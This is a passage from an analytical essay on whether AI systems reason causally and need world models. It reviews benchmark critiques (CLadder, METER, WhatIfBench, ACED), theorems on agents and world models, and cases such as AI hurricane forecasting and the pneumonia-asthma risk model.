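Clarke and colleagues doubt that even a score of 94.7% shows causal reasoning. CLadder's templates leave patterns in the questions, which a model could have learned from copies of the test that have been online since 2023. Questions that ask whether an action increases the chance of something often give two probabilities first, and comparing them nearly always gives the right answer, though the question about having a sister is one of the exceptions.

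To find out how many questions such patterns could answer, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees. It received only surface features, such as the length of the question, a few of the numbers and whether words like "increase" appeared. It answered 87% of the questions correctly. They also trained four small language models on CLadder questions. The models' accuracy started between 52% and 64%, and all four passed 94% after 16,000 examples.

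When the researchers next deleted the causal diagram and the background from each question, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A single word could matter more than the diagram. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost never did after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working".

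Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely exploit superficial patterns, but the deletions are weaker evidence for this than the researchers suggest. Someone who knows how doctors assign treatments can guess the missing diagram from a question's wording. Some questions can also be answered without the numbers. In one, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The task is to decide whether talent affects how hard these students work. The answer is no, whatever the correlation is. Less talented students needed more effort to get in, which produces the correlation even though neither quality affects the other.

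The scores for particular kinds of question also suggest that GPT-5.5 did not mainly rely on the random forest's shortcuts:

| Kind of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals where fixed rules decide the outcome | 48.6% | 94.0% |
| Effect of a treatment on those who received it | 99.0% | 88.6% |

On the counterfactuals, surface features predicted the answers no better than guessing, yet GPT-5.5 did very well. On treatment effects, the same features predicted the answers almost perfectly, and GPT-5.5 did worse. A model that relied mainly on these features should have done well on treatment effects and poorly on counterfactuals. GPT-5.5 might instead have learned subtler shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues found some in CLadder's program, where knowing which story a question uses is often enough to predict the answer, whatever the probabilities.

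Clarke and colleagues also used CounterBench, another test of formal counterfactuals. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% with reasoning, no better than guessing, while the random forest scored 79.1%. But *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6% for GPT-5.5 on the same test. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and every OpenAI model they tried, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to 50%. These models differ greatly in ability, so the set-up is at least as likely a cause of the low scores as the models are. Until someone explains the 33-point gap, neither figure is good evidence about whether success on CLadder carries over to CounterBench.

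There are similar doubts about whether training can improve causal reasoning. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to questions about causal diagrams. This training generalised better than training on example answers, including to other kinds of causal question, but only for some combinations of model size and training question, and only if the model was already fairly competent. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports gains that persisted when the questions were changed and when noise was added. Clarke and colleagues object that the study did not test whether the models had learned shortcuts.

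*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that CLadder gives the model the diagram and the figures. CLadder scores therefore cannot show whether a model would notice a missing fact when asked for advice.

### Reasoning from a passage

People usually get causal information from ordinary prose, as a reader of a driving manual does. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 4,145 short passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. In one example, a medical report describes a blocked artery that damaged a patient's heart over four hours without treatment. The questions ask what cut off the blood supply, what would happen if doctors performed a procedure that reopens arteries, and whether the damage would have been smaller if they had found the blockage earlier. Because all three questions are about the same passage, differences in the text cannot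 explain differences in scores between the three kinds of question.

| | Stated cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-Next, trained to reason | 90.4% | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-Next, trained to follow instructions | 89.6% | 75.1% | 64.5% |

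These scores are for models that saw no worked examples. With examples, Gemini 3 Pro reached 77.5% on counterfactuals.

Li and colleagues report that the scores of models trained to reason fall less as the questions get harder. This was true of Qwen3-Next, whose reasoning version fell 19.8 points from the easiest questions to the hardest, while the other version fell 25.1. But GPT-5, which scored higher than GPT-4o throughout, fell about as much, by 20.8 points compared with 20.5. Size made a clearer difference. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters found stated causes as well as one with 32 billion, but scored 43% on counterfactuals, compared with 61% for the larger model.

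The easiest questions ask for a cause that the passage states, sometimes with a word such as "because", so a good reader can find it without causal reasoning. These questions are not about association in Pearl's sense. Part of the fall in performance on the harder questions therefore comes from having to infer answers that the passage doesn't state.

The errors suggest that models also go wrong by adding to the passage. About half of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes on counterfactuals were answers that included something the passage did not support. In the medical example, a model might choose the answer that the procedure will halve mortality, when the report contains no such figure. METER marks this wrong even if the figure is true of such patients in general. The model has failed to keep to the passage more than it has failed to understand causes. This kind of mistake would still matter to a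 driver who described the new windscreen coating and got the manuals' old advice. When the researchers pointed out the relevant sentences in the prompt, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the kind of question.

The answer key may account for some of the remaining gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct answers to the intervention and counterfactual questions, and people then edited them. People taking the test disagreed with the key on 9% of the counterfactuals, and either they or the key could be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) presents a way to find errors in a key by looking for questions that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones do. Of the benchmark questions this method flagged, 81% had wrong or debatable answers, compared with 3% of the others.

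### Open-ended what-ifs

Many what-if questions have no single right answer. Wang and colleagues collected 220 of them for WhatIfBench, mostly from websites where people discuss imaginary science and alternative history. Models write free-prose answers to questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on.

To score an answer, GPT-5.4 first breaks it into claims and the causal links between them. The process score is the share of those links that the answer clearly supports. GPT-5.4 also grades the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two:

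| Model | Process | Requirements | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a missing or unsupported step between a change and its supposed consequence, which appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek's. Some answers also brought back real-world facts that the what-if had ruled out. For example, an answer might describe life without smartphones and then have people order taxis through an app. This fault appeared in 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30% to 39% of the other models'.

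The process score measures whether an answer is coherent, and Wang and colleagues say clearly that it does not measure whether the answer is true. An essay that carefully explained how wipers cause rain and how the rain causes crashes could get full marks for process. Checking the essay against the list of requirements might reveal the mistake, but only if the list covered that mechanism.

Wang and colleagues also give no scores for people. They describe the test as far from solved, but nobody knows whether a well-informed person writing at the same length would score 95 or 65. A low score is plausible because the grader, GPT-5.4, had instructions to reject any link the answer left implicit, and good writers leave obvious links implicit.

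Using one model to grade others is risky, especially when the winner comes from the same company as the grader. Chang and Geng found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to respond sensibly to criticism when GPT-4o graded it, but the stronger GPT-5.2 judged that it gave in too easily. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their grading with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, and no final score moved by more than 1.6 points. The scores also correlated fairly well with those of human graders (0.83, compared with 0.94 between the humans). Favouritism therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking, though both graders could favour the same style of explanation.

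All these scores are for models that their makers have since replaced. *Caliper* included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The newest models in METER were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the newest in WhatIfBench were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Clarke and colleagues tested the newest model in any of the four studies, GPT-5.6 Sol, on CLadder and CounterBench. None of the studies tested GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The best score on CLadder rose from 70% to 95% in about three years, so METER's 73% on counterfactuals is a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

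## Whether acting well requires a causal model, and whether acting supplies one

People can act well without being able to explain what they do. Most cyclists, for example, can turn a corner but cannot describe how they do it. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and proposed that a machine which keeps sensing and reacting needs no internal model of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough different tasks must have such a model. If they are right, a language model driving a car would also need one, and it might get part of it by acting, as Friston thinks a child does.

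### Adapting when conditions change

An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), concerns agents that adapt to new conditions. The agent makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The environment is a set of variables linked by causes, and the agent may not observe all of them. A change in conditions is an intervention on these variables, or a mixture in which one intervention happens with some probability and another happens otherwise. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls below the best possible average.

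They prove that if an agent has zero regret under every such mixture, its decisions determine the causal diagram of all the variables that affect the payoff, and the probabilities that go with it. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average. An agent with small regret must have an approximate causal model, which may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with the causal model can work out the best decision after any of these changes.

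The two brake-light models show how decisions can reveal a cause. An agent has to bet on whether a passing car will slow down, and it earns a point for each correct bet. In a share q of the cars, someone holds the speed steady. In all the others, a mechanic switches the brake lights on by hand. If c is the chance that a car slows after the mechanic has switched on its lights, whatever the reason, the agent should bet on slowing as long as

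(1 − q) × c > 1/2

As q rises from zero, the point at which the agent changes its bet depends on what slows the car. If the lights slow the car, c is 1 and the agent changes its bet when q reaches one half. If only the pedal slows the car, c is 0.5, because half the drivers are pressing the pedal anyway. The two bets are then equally good when q is zero, and the agent should bet against slowing as soon as q rises above zero. We can therefore tell the two models apart from the bets of an agent that adapts perfectly, though not from footage of ordinary traffic.

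Few real systems meet the theorem's conditions. The agent has to do well under every mixture of interventions, including interventions on variables it can't see. A car that copes with rain, darkness and snow has handled only a small part of that range. The theorem also covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged, such as forecasts and diagnoses, so it doesn't apply to steering. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which actions change the environment.

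The agent in these proofs also knows which change has occurred. A driver who hires a car with the new windscreen coating may not know the coating is there, and would have to work out from the view through the glass that the wipers no longer matter. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* examines what an agent has to remember when, like this driver, it isn't told which environment it is in.

### Reading beliefs from choices

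The 2025 theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues covers agents whose actions affect their environment. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals consist of sub-goals in a fixed order, possibly with a choice between several such sequences, and the depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to a certain depth, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 is at least 80% as likely to succeed as a perfect agent. If a perfect agent would succeed 60% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 48% of the time.

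The proof recovers the probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals. Imagine a car at the foot of an icy ramp. Each time it accelerates, it reaches the top with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise slides back. The agent can achieve its goal in two ways. It can flash its lights and then reach the top at most k times in ten attempts, or it can sound its horn and then reach the top more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of the two, so it should choose the likelier one:

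| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Horn |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Horn |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Horn |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Lights |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Lights |

The agent switches from horn to lights at k = 3, so an observer can estimate the probability of reaching the top as 3/10. This also works with an imperfect agent. With a failure rate of 0.2, the agent still has to sound the horn at k = 2, because 38% is less than four fifths of 62%. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the observer can reconstruct all the transition probabilities, which amount to a world model in the strict sense. The observer needs only the agent's choices, so the theorem holds for any design and any kind of training.

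### How accurate the model must be

If P is the true probability of a transition, n is the depth of the goals and δ is the failure rate, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one to get into position and take the action and another for the outcome. The opening signal uses one more, so a depth of 51 allows 25 attempts. With a failure rate of 0.2, the denominator is 50 × 0.8 = 40. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/40), or about 0.11. For a probability of 0.01, it is at most √(0.0198/40), or about 0.022, more than twice the probability itself.

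An agent can therefore be competent at these goals without having learned about a rare hazard. Suppose a car skids on a certain bend once in 100 times. The chance of no skids in 25 attempts is 78%, so even a perfect agent would bet on none. It would make the same bet at any skid probability below about 2.7%, including zero. Its choices would begin to reveal the one-in-100 risk only at 69 attempts (a depth of 139). If the agent's failure rate is 0.2, the bound guarantees an error of no more than half the true risk only at 495 attempts (a depth of 991).

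The theorem also assumes that the agent can return to any state, but a car that has gone over a cliff can't return to the road to try again. The hazards that matter most to a passenger are therefore often outside the theorem's scope, as well as rare.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They trained the agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The bound guarantees nothing for such agents, but the recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

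Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that cares only about the next step can do its task perfectly without a world model. It only has to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. If braking gives the best chance of being stationary a second from now, the agent should brake, whether that chance is 60% or 90%.

This doesn't apply to language models, even though they predict one token at a time. In pre-training, a language model has to give the probability of each possible next token, not just choose the likeliest, so it does learn transition probabilities, though for text and not for roads. A model that developers then train by reinforcement learning on long tasks also has to look further ahead than the next token.

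The theorem also shows less about the inside of an agent than its title suggests. It proves that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the agent uses a model to decide. A huge look-up table with the right first action for every either-or goal would also satisfy the theorem. Finding out whether a system uses a model still takes experiments like the ones on the taxi network, in which researchers edited the represented position and observed the next turn. Failure doesn't prove that an agent lacks a model either, because it may have one and still plan badly.

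### Less than a causal diagram

Transition probabilities describe how one state leads to the next under each action, but not how the parts of a state affect each other. When a driver presses the brake pedal, the next state has the brake lights on and the car slowing. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can plan its stops perfectly without knowing whether the lights slow the car or only the pedal does.

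The difference matters when something other than the agent's usual actions changes the car. If a bulb fails, an agent with the pedal model knows the brakes still work, while one with the lights model would expect them to fail. An agent that could switch the lights by hand would also need to know what switching them does, because it would be one of the agent's actions. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

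Nayebi (2026) proves with a small example in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even perfect transition probabilities don't settle counterfactual questions. In driving terms, suppose there are two routes to the airport and each has a jam on half of all days. A driver takes the northern route and meets a jam. Would the southern route have been clear? It would have been jammed too if the same events block both routes, but clear if traffic always jams exactly one route. Each route has a 50% chance of a jam in both cases, so a driver who had learned those chances exactly could choose as well as possible each morning without knowing the answer.

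### Chance, hidden facts and partial competence

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. Tossing a coin over every either-or goal would always give an agent at least half the best possible chance of success, so beyond that limit an agent's choices need not reveal anything. Randomness loosens the guarantee. For the transition with a probability of 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.2, the largest possible error rises from 0.11 to about 0.21.

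Cifuentes also recovers the probabilities from much simpler goals. At the icy ramp, one could ask the agent either to reach the top on its next attempt or to fail three times in a row. A perfect agent would aim for the three failures, because their probability is 0.34 and the probability of reaching the top is 0.30. If the second option were four failures in a row, its probability would be only 0.24, so the agent would aim for the top. These two choices show that the probability of reaching the top is between 0.28 and 0.32.

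Real drivers don't see the whole state of the road. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents with a partial view but finds the result odd. The goals in the proof refer to the true state, so an agent might achieve one without noticing. The best strategy after the first action is to move at random, which works because there is no deadline. He warns that the result might be false if time mattered, and that an agent whose goals concerned only what it could observe would not need to know about the parts of the world it couldn't see.

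Nayebi's treatment is more useful for driving because it covers what an agent has to predict and remember. His theorems concern an agent that bets on what it will observe after a series of actions, and they require it to do well only on average. A yes-or-no bet on whether a pedestrian will step out shows only whether the agent's estimate is above or below 50%, since a good agent makes the same bet at 60% as at 95%. To recover the estimate itself, one can have the agent choose between betting on the pedestrian and entering a lottery with known odds, and then vary the odds. With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points for an agent that always chooses correctly.

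He also proves that such an agent needs a memory. Suppose the agent sees an empty pavement on two occasions, but on one of them a child ran behind a parked van two seconds earlier. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two occasions will make the same bet on both, and if the right bets clearly differ, it will get one wrong. The result applies only to distinctions that the bets test, so an agent whose training never included children behind vans need not remember the child.

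In practice an agent is usually good at some goals and poor at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls short of the required competence, its behaviour fits both the true model of the environment and a false one that differs in at least one transition, so observing the behaviour isn't enough to tell which is right. According to the paper, the main difficulty is rare transitions and bottlenecks, which are states that an agent has to pass through to get anywhere else. A car's clean record on ordinary roads might therefore be compatible with a badly wrong model of black ice.

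### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

All these theorems start from an agent that already acts well. A system that learns from records of other people's actions faces a problem that Pedro Ortega and colleagues called self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). A model trained to continue sequences treats an action it has just chosen as evidence about the world, as if an expert had chosen it for a good reason.

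Suppose a bridge is open on 70% of days, and expert drivers learn from the radio whether it is open today. They turn left towards it on 99% of open days and 1% of closed days. A network trains on recordings of their driving that leave out the radio. It learns that a left turn is strong evidence that the bridge is open, which is true when an expert is driving. When the network drives, it has no information about whether the bridge is open that day, so it turns left about 70% of the time. After turning left, it continues the sequence as if an expert had made the turn, and gives the bridge a 99.6% chance of being open.

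The car then passes a handwritten "bridge closed" sign. Such signs are ten times as common on closed days as on open ones. The network's estimate that the bridge is open falls only to 96%, so the car drives on. If the network had not counted its own left turn as evidence, its estimate would have fallen from 70% to 19%, and the car would have turned back. In Pearl's notation, the network used P(open | left turn) when it should have used P(open | do(left turn)), which is still 70% because turning left does not affect whether the bridge is open.

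The remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, so that it learns from what it sees and not from what it has just done. One way to do this is to let the network act during training and have it predict, at each step, what an informed expert would do next. Its own left turns then occur as often on closed days as on open ones, so it learns to disregard them. One of the remedies for the dashboard brake light also involves asking an expert about situations that the network's own actions have produced.

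A language model can treat its own guesses as evidence. In its training text, people who write that a bridge is open usually have grounds for saying so. If the model generates the same sentence by chance, that sentence becomes part of the input for its later predictions, and the model may plan a route around a fact it made up.

### What a system's own actions can teach

Learning from its own actions should correct this delusion in a system. The system chose each action using only its input and perhaps a random draw, so no hidden knowledge influenced the choice. Its record of what tends to follow an action, given the same input, therefore gives a fair estimate of what the action does. Reinforcement learning provides such data, but recordings of human drivers often don't.

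Such data cover only what the system tries. A car that always runs its wipers in rain gathers no evidence about driving in rain without them, however far it drives. To get that evidence, it would have to switch them off in the rain now and then, which would put its passengers at risk.

A system's actions also don't teach it about causes that it never changes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* surveys both systems that learn to act directly from demonstrations and systems that first learn a world model and then plan with it.

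In the kind of planning systems this 2026 survey covers, the world model has to predict what each action would do in the scene ahead, so it matters which features of the scene the model relies on.

Suppose a car practises braking at random moments in a town where wet roads are always dark and dry roads are always pale. Its world model learns that the car needs 75 feet to stop from 30 mph on a pale road and 150 feet on a dark one. In the next town, the tarmac is dark even when dry, and the concrete ring road stays pale in the rain. The model now predicts 150 feet on dry tarmac, which only makes the car brake too early. On wet concrete it predicts 75 feet, so the car brakes too late and hits an obstacle 100 feet ahead.

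Braking at random ensured that nothing else explained the link between braking and stopping. It did not separate the effect of colour from that of water, because the car never changed either. Accuracy on new drives in the first town would not reveal this fault, but a tester could look for it by recolouring the road in the images, keeping the braking the same, and checking whether the predicted distance changes. The traffic generators that *CausalDrive* criticises fail to respond to the action, while this model's predictions depend on an irrelevant colour. A good test therefore varies the action and the appearance of the scene separately.

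### Asking about experiments

Some researchers have tried to get the benefit of experiments without experimenting on the system under study. In Roy and Parbhoo's method, a separate program queries a language model about interventions. They tested the method on Corr2Cause, a set of problems in which the model is told which variables are correlated or independent and must judge whether a causal claim follows. The language model GLM-5.1 scored 34 out of 100 when it answered directly and 93 with the program's help. A small model fine-tuned on about 206,000 examples had scored 92.

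The improvement suggests that using a program to keep track of the candidate diagrams helps. It doesn't show that the method discovers causes by intervening, since nobody sets any variable. The variables have names like A and B, so the language model has only the list of correlations to work from, and its answers about interventions can't contain causal information that the list lacks.

Roy and Parbhoo report that their method far outperforms fine-tuned models on a larger version of the test, with up to 24 variables. These results are very hard to interpret because the correct answer to all 18,000 questions is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%.

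The paper's example of why similar diagrams are hard to tell apart also contains a mistake. It compares a chain, in which V1 affects V2 and V2 affects V3, with a fork, in which V2 affects both V1 and V3. The paper states that these diagrams are not observationally equivalent in the technical sense, but they are a standard example of observational equivalence. In both, V1 and V3 are correlated but become independent once V2 is known, so correlations alone cannot distinguish the diagrams. To tell them apart, someone has to set V1 and see whether V3 changes.

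### Running the experiments

In Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, language models do set the variables, though in a simulator.

The main part of their benchmark gives a model a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. The model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. In each experiment, it either records 400 units as they are running or sets any of the controls on a fresh batch of 400.

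The simulator has a hidden causal model that would mislead anyone who relied on correlations. In some cases, a confounder makes a useless control look effective or a useful one look harmful. In others, a control improves the reported result but not the real one, as adjusting a fuel gauge would improve a van's apparent fuel economy. A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the benefit of the best fix the simulator can find, but the answer is accepted only if the model also gives a largely correct account of the causes.

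OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had its answer accepted in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. Chen and colleagues traced how far each investigation got. These figures come from each model's first run:

| Step reached | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause, on its own | 94% | 59% | 55% |
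| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 44% | 49% |
| Ran a fix that works | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a fix that works | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Also explained the causes | 41% | 17% | 11% |

Models that found a working fix nearly always recommended it, so they had little trouble recognising success. GPT-6 Astra usually tried the right control but missed the right dose or a second control the fix also needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test the right control, or turned it the wrong way.

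For more than half of its working fixes, Claude did not give a correct account of the causes. This is compatible with the theorems, which concern agents that succeed across a very wide range of goals or conditions, whereas someone can repair one machine by trying things until it works.

A very simple program found a working fix in about 51% of cases, almost as often as the best model, GPT-6 Astra, at 53%. Choosing controls and doses at random succeeded in 13%. The program measured which controls correlated most strongly with the result, tested them and kept what worked. The correlations were good enough for choosing what to try, and testing then showed which ones were misleading. But the program was poor at explaining the causes, and it never solved cases with two independent causes or cases in which a treatment helped one group and harmed another. No language model solved more than 6% of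 either kind.

The models did much better when the question told them what to compare. On a separate set of yes-or-no questions about causal effects and probabilities, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% with at least one version of the software that ran them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also among the best on harder causal questions and decisions, scoring 90%, but it almost never repaired a failing system, so a model can evidently know how to interpret an experiment without knowing which experiment to run.

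Part of the difficulty was keeping track of results. In the standard set-up, a model gets only its latest result and its own notes, although it can also run code on the stored data. GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56% when it was given the full history. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate did not improve, and it varied between 22% and 43% across runs, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

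The benchmark also removes a language model's main advantage, which is what it has read. The controls have realistic names, but the software assigns their causal roles at random, so a model that has read every greenhouse manual gains nothing from it and may be misled. This is a fair way to test whether a model can learn causes from experiments alone. But a mechanic with a stalling engine starts from the manual, which lists the most likely faults, and uses experiments to find which one this engine has. Chen and colleagues propose a version in which knowledge of the field narrows the search without revealing the answer, which would be much closer to the mechanic's job.

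## When it is unsafe to rely on a system without causal grasp

A mechanic repairing an engine has to know what each adjustment would do, but many other decisions depend only on what is going to happen. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker deciding whether to invest in a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain, while the umbrella is worth taking whenever rain is likely enough, whatever causes it.

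Suppose someone would pay £1 to avoid carrying an umbrella and £5 to avoid getting soaked. They should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 20%. A forecaster could estimate that chance without knowing why clouds bring rain. The decision also relies on the causal fact that umbrellas keep people dry, but the person already knows this, so the forecast doesn't have to include it.

### Forecasting a hurricane

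Hurricane forecasts are a serious version of the umbrella case, because people use them to decide whether to leave the coast and have no way to move the storm. Conventional models predict a storm's path by solving equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. The model in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) instead learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. Like a language model, it builds a long prediction step by step. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

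According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the model also predicted storms' paths better than the U.S. National Hurricane Center's forecasters did in their official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September, by as much as 30% at five days. Preliminary figures in Lowry (2026), *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, showed it still ahead in mid-October.

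Before Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), so it proves little by itself. But the official comparison also covers a very busy Pacific season, and the results for 2025 were similar. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind's model located about 90% of 41 storms more accurately than Europe's leading physics-based system.

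The model is less impressive at forecasting a storm's strength, where it only matched the official forecasts. Chalumeau and colleagues found that it tends to underestimate the strongest winds. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center says that individual models' predictions can change wildly from one run to the next. Specialists decide which models to trust for a given storm and how to blend them.

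Nobody fully understands why DeepMind's weather model works so well with such coarse data, which describe the atmosphere in squares 28 kilometres across. It may have learned a good deal of physics. People can use its forecasts to decide whether to evacuate without knowing whether it has, because their decision won't change the storm's path. But they would need to know before relying on it to predict whether cooling the sea in front of a storm would weaken it, because the model learned from seas that nobody had cooled.

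A model that forecast deaths instead of winds would be much easier to misuse. Suppose that in past hurricanes few people died in towns in the storm's path, because everyone had left, and more died in nearby towns, where people had stayed. The model would correctly predict few deaths in the storm's path. An official who concluded that people there could stay at home would be making a fatal mistake.

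### Asthma and pneumonia

Medical researchers found the same problem in the 1990s, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. When one patient who had died was compared with one who had survived, both from the same set of records, the network gave the higher risk to the one who had died 86% of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, did so 77% of the time.

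Another program in the project learned rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was a true pattern in the records. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that they usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

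Acting on a correct prediction could have killed people, as these invented figures show. Suppose 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma go to intensive care and 50 die, while 110 out of every 1,000 patients without asthma die. An accurate model predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 11% for the others. A hospital that sends home everyone with a risk below 6% will send home all the patients with asthma. If 200 of them die at home, the policy has caused 150 more deaths.

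In Pearl's notation, the model estimated P(death | asthma), which was 5%, but the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which was 20%. Testing the model on patients outside its training data would not have revealed the problem, because those with asthma had also gone to intensive care. As with the wipers, the association would have misled anyone using it to decide what to do.

The researchers never used the neural networks on patients, so nobody died from this mistake. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks too, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns they didn't know about.

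This worry was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It learned the asthma pattern again and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as being at lower risk. They suspect these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The readable model was slightly more accurate than the less readable ones they compared it with, so in this case they did not have to give up accuracy to see what it had learned.

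### Five questions about a use

The pneumonia model would have been fine for estimating how many beds would become free next week, provided the hospital went on treating patients as before. Whether it is safe to rely on a system therefore depends on the use as well as the system. Five questions help, in this order:

1. Will someone use the output to change the thing it predicts, or something that affects it?
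2. Will conditions differ from those in which people tested the system?
3. Will using the system alter the data that it later learns from, or that people use to judge it?
4. Are its errors costly or irreversible?
5. Does anyone check the output independently before it takes effect?

If the answers to questions 1 to 3 are all no, the user only has to judge from the system's past predictions whether it is accurate enough for the purpose. If any answer is yes, somebody has to know what the change will do. The answers to questions 4 and 5 then determine how good that knowledge has to be and whether it can come from outside the system.

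A language model trained on every driving manual is safer to rely on for theory test revision than for driving a car. The exam questions will be much like the ones in its training data, a mistake loses the learner a mark or two, and the learner can look up the answer. A model that drives the car changes what happens on the road and meets conditions that no manual describes. Its mistakes can kill people, and a passenger may have less than a second to notice one.

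### Asking for advice

A language model can influence events without controlling anything, because people act on its advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, from June 2026, examines whether models warn users about weak causal evidence. Each of its six business scenarios describes a correlation that has an obvious explanation other than one thing causing the other. In one, consultants wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI tools, but the firm might have improved its procedures at the same time.

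The study put each scenario to four models in two ways, as an academic question about causes and as a request for management advice. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with the causal claim, such as a confounder. In a separate round, the models gave advice and then received a one-sentence reminder to reconsider their judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships". The table gives the share of cautious replies:

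| Model | Academic question | Request for advice | Advice after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
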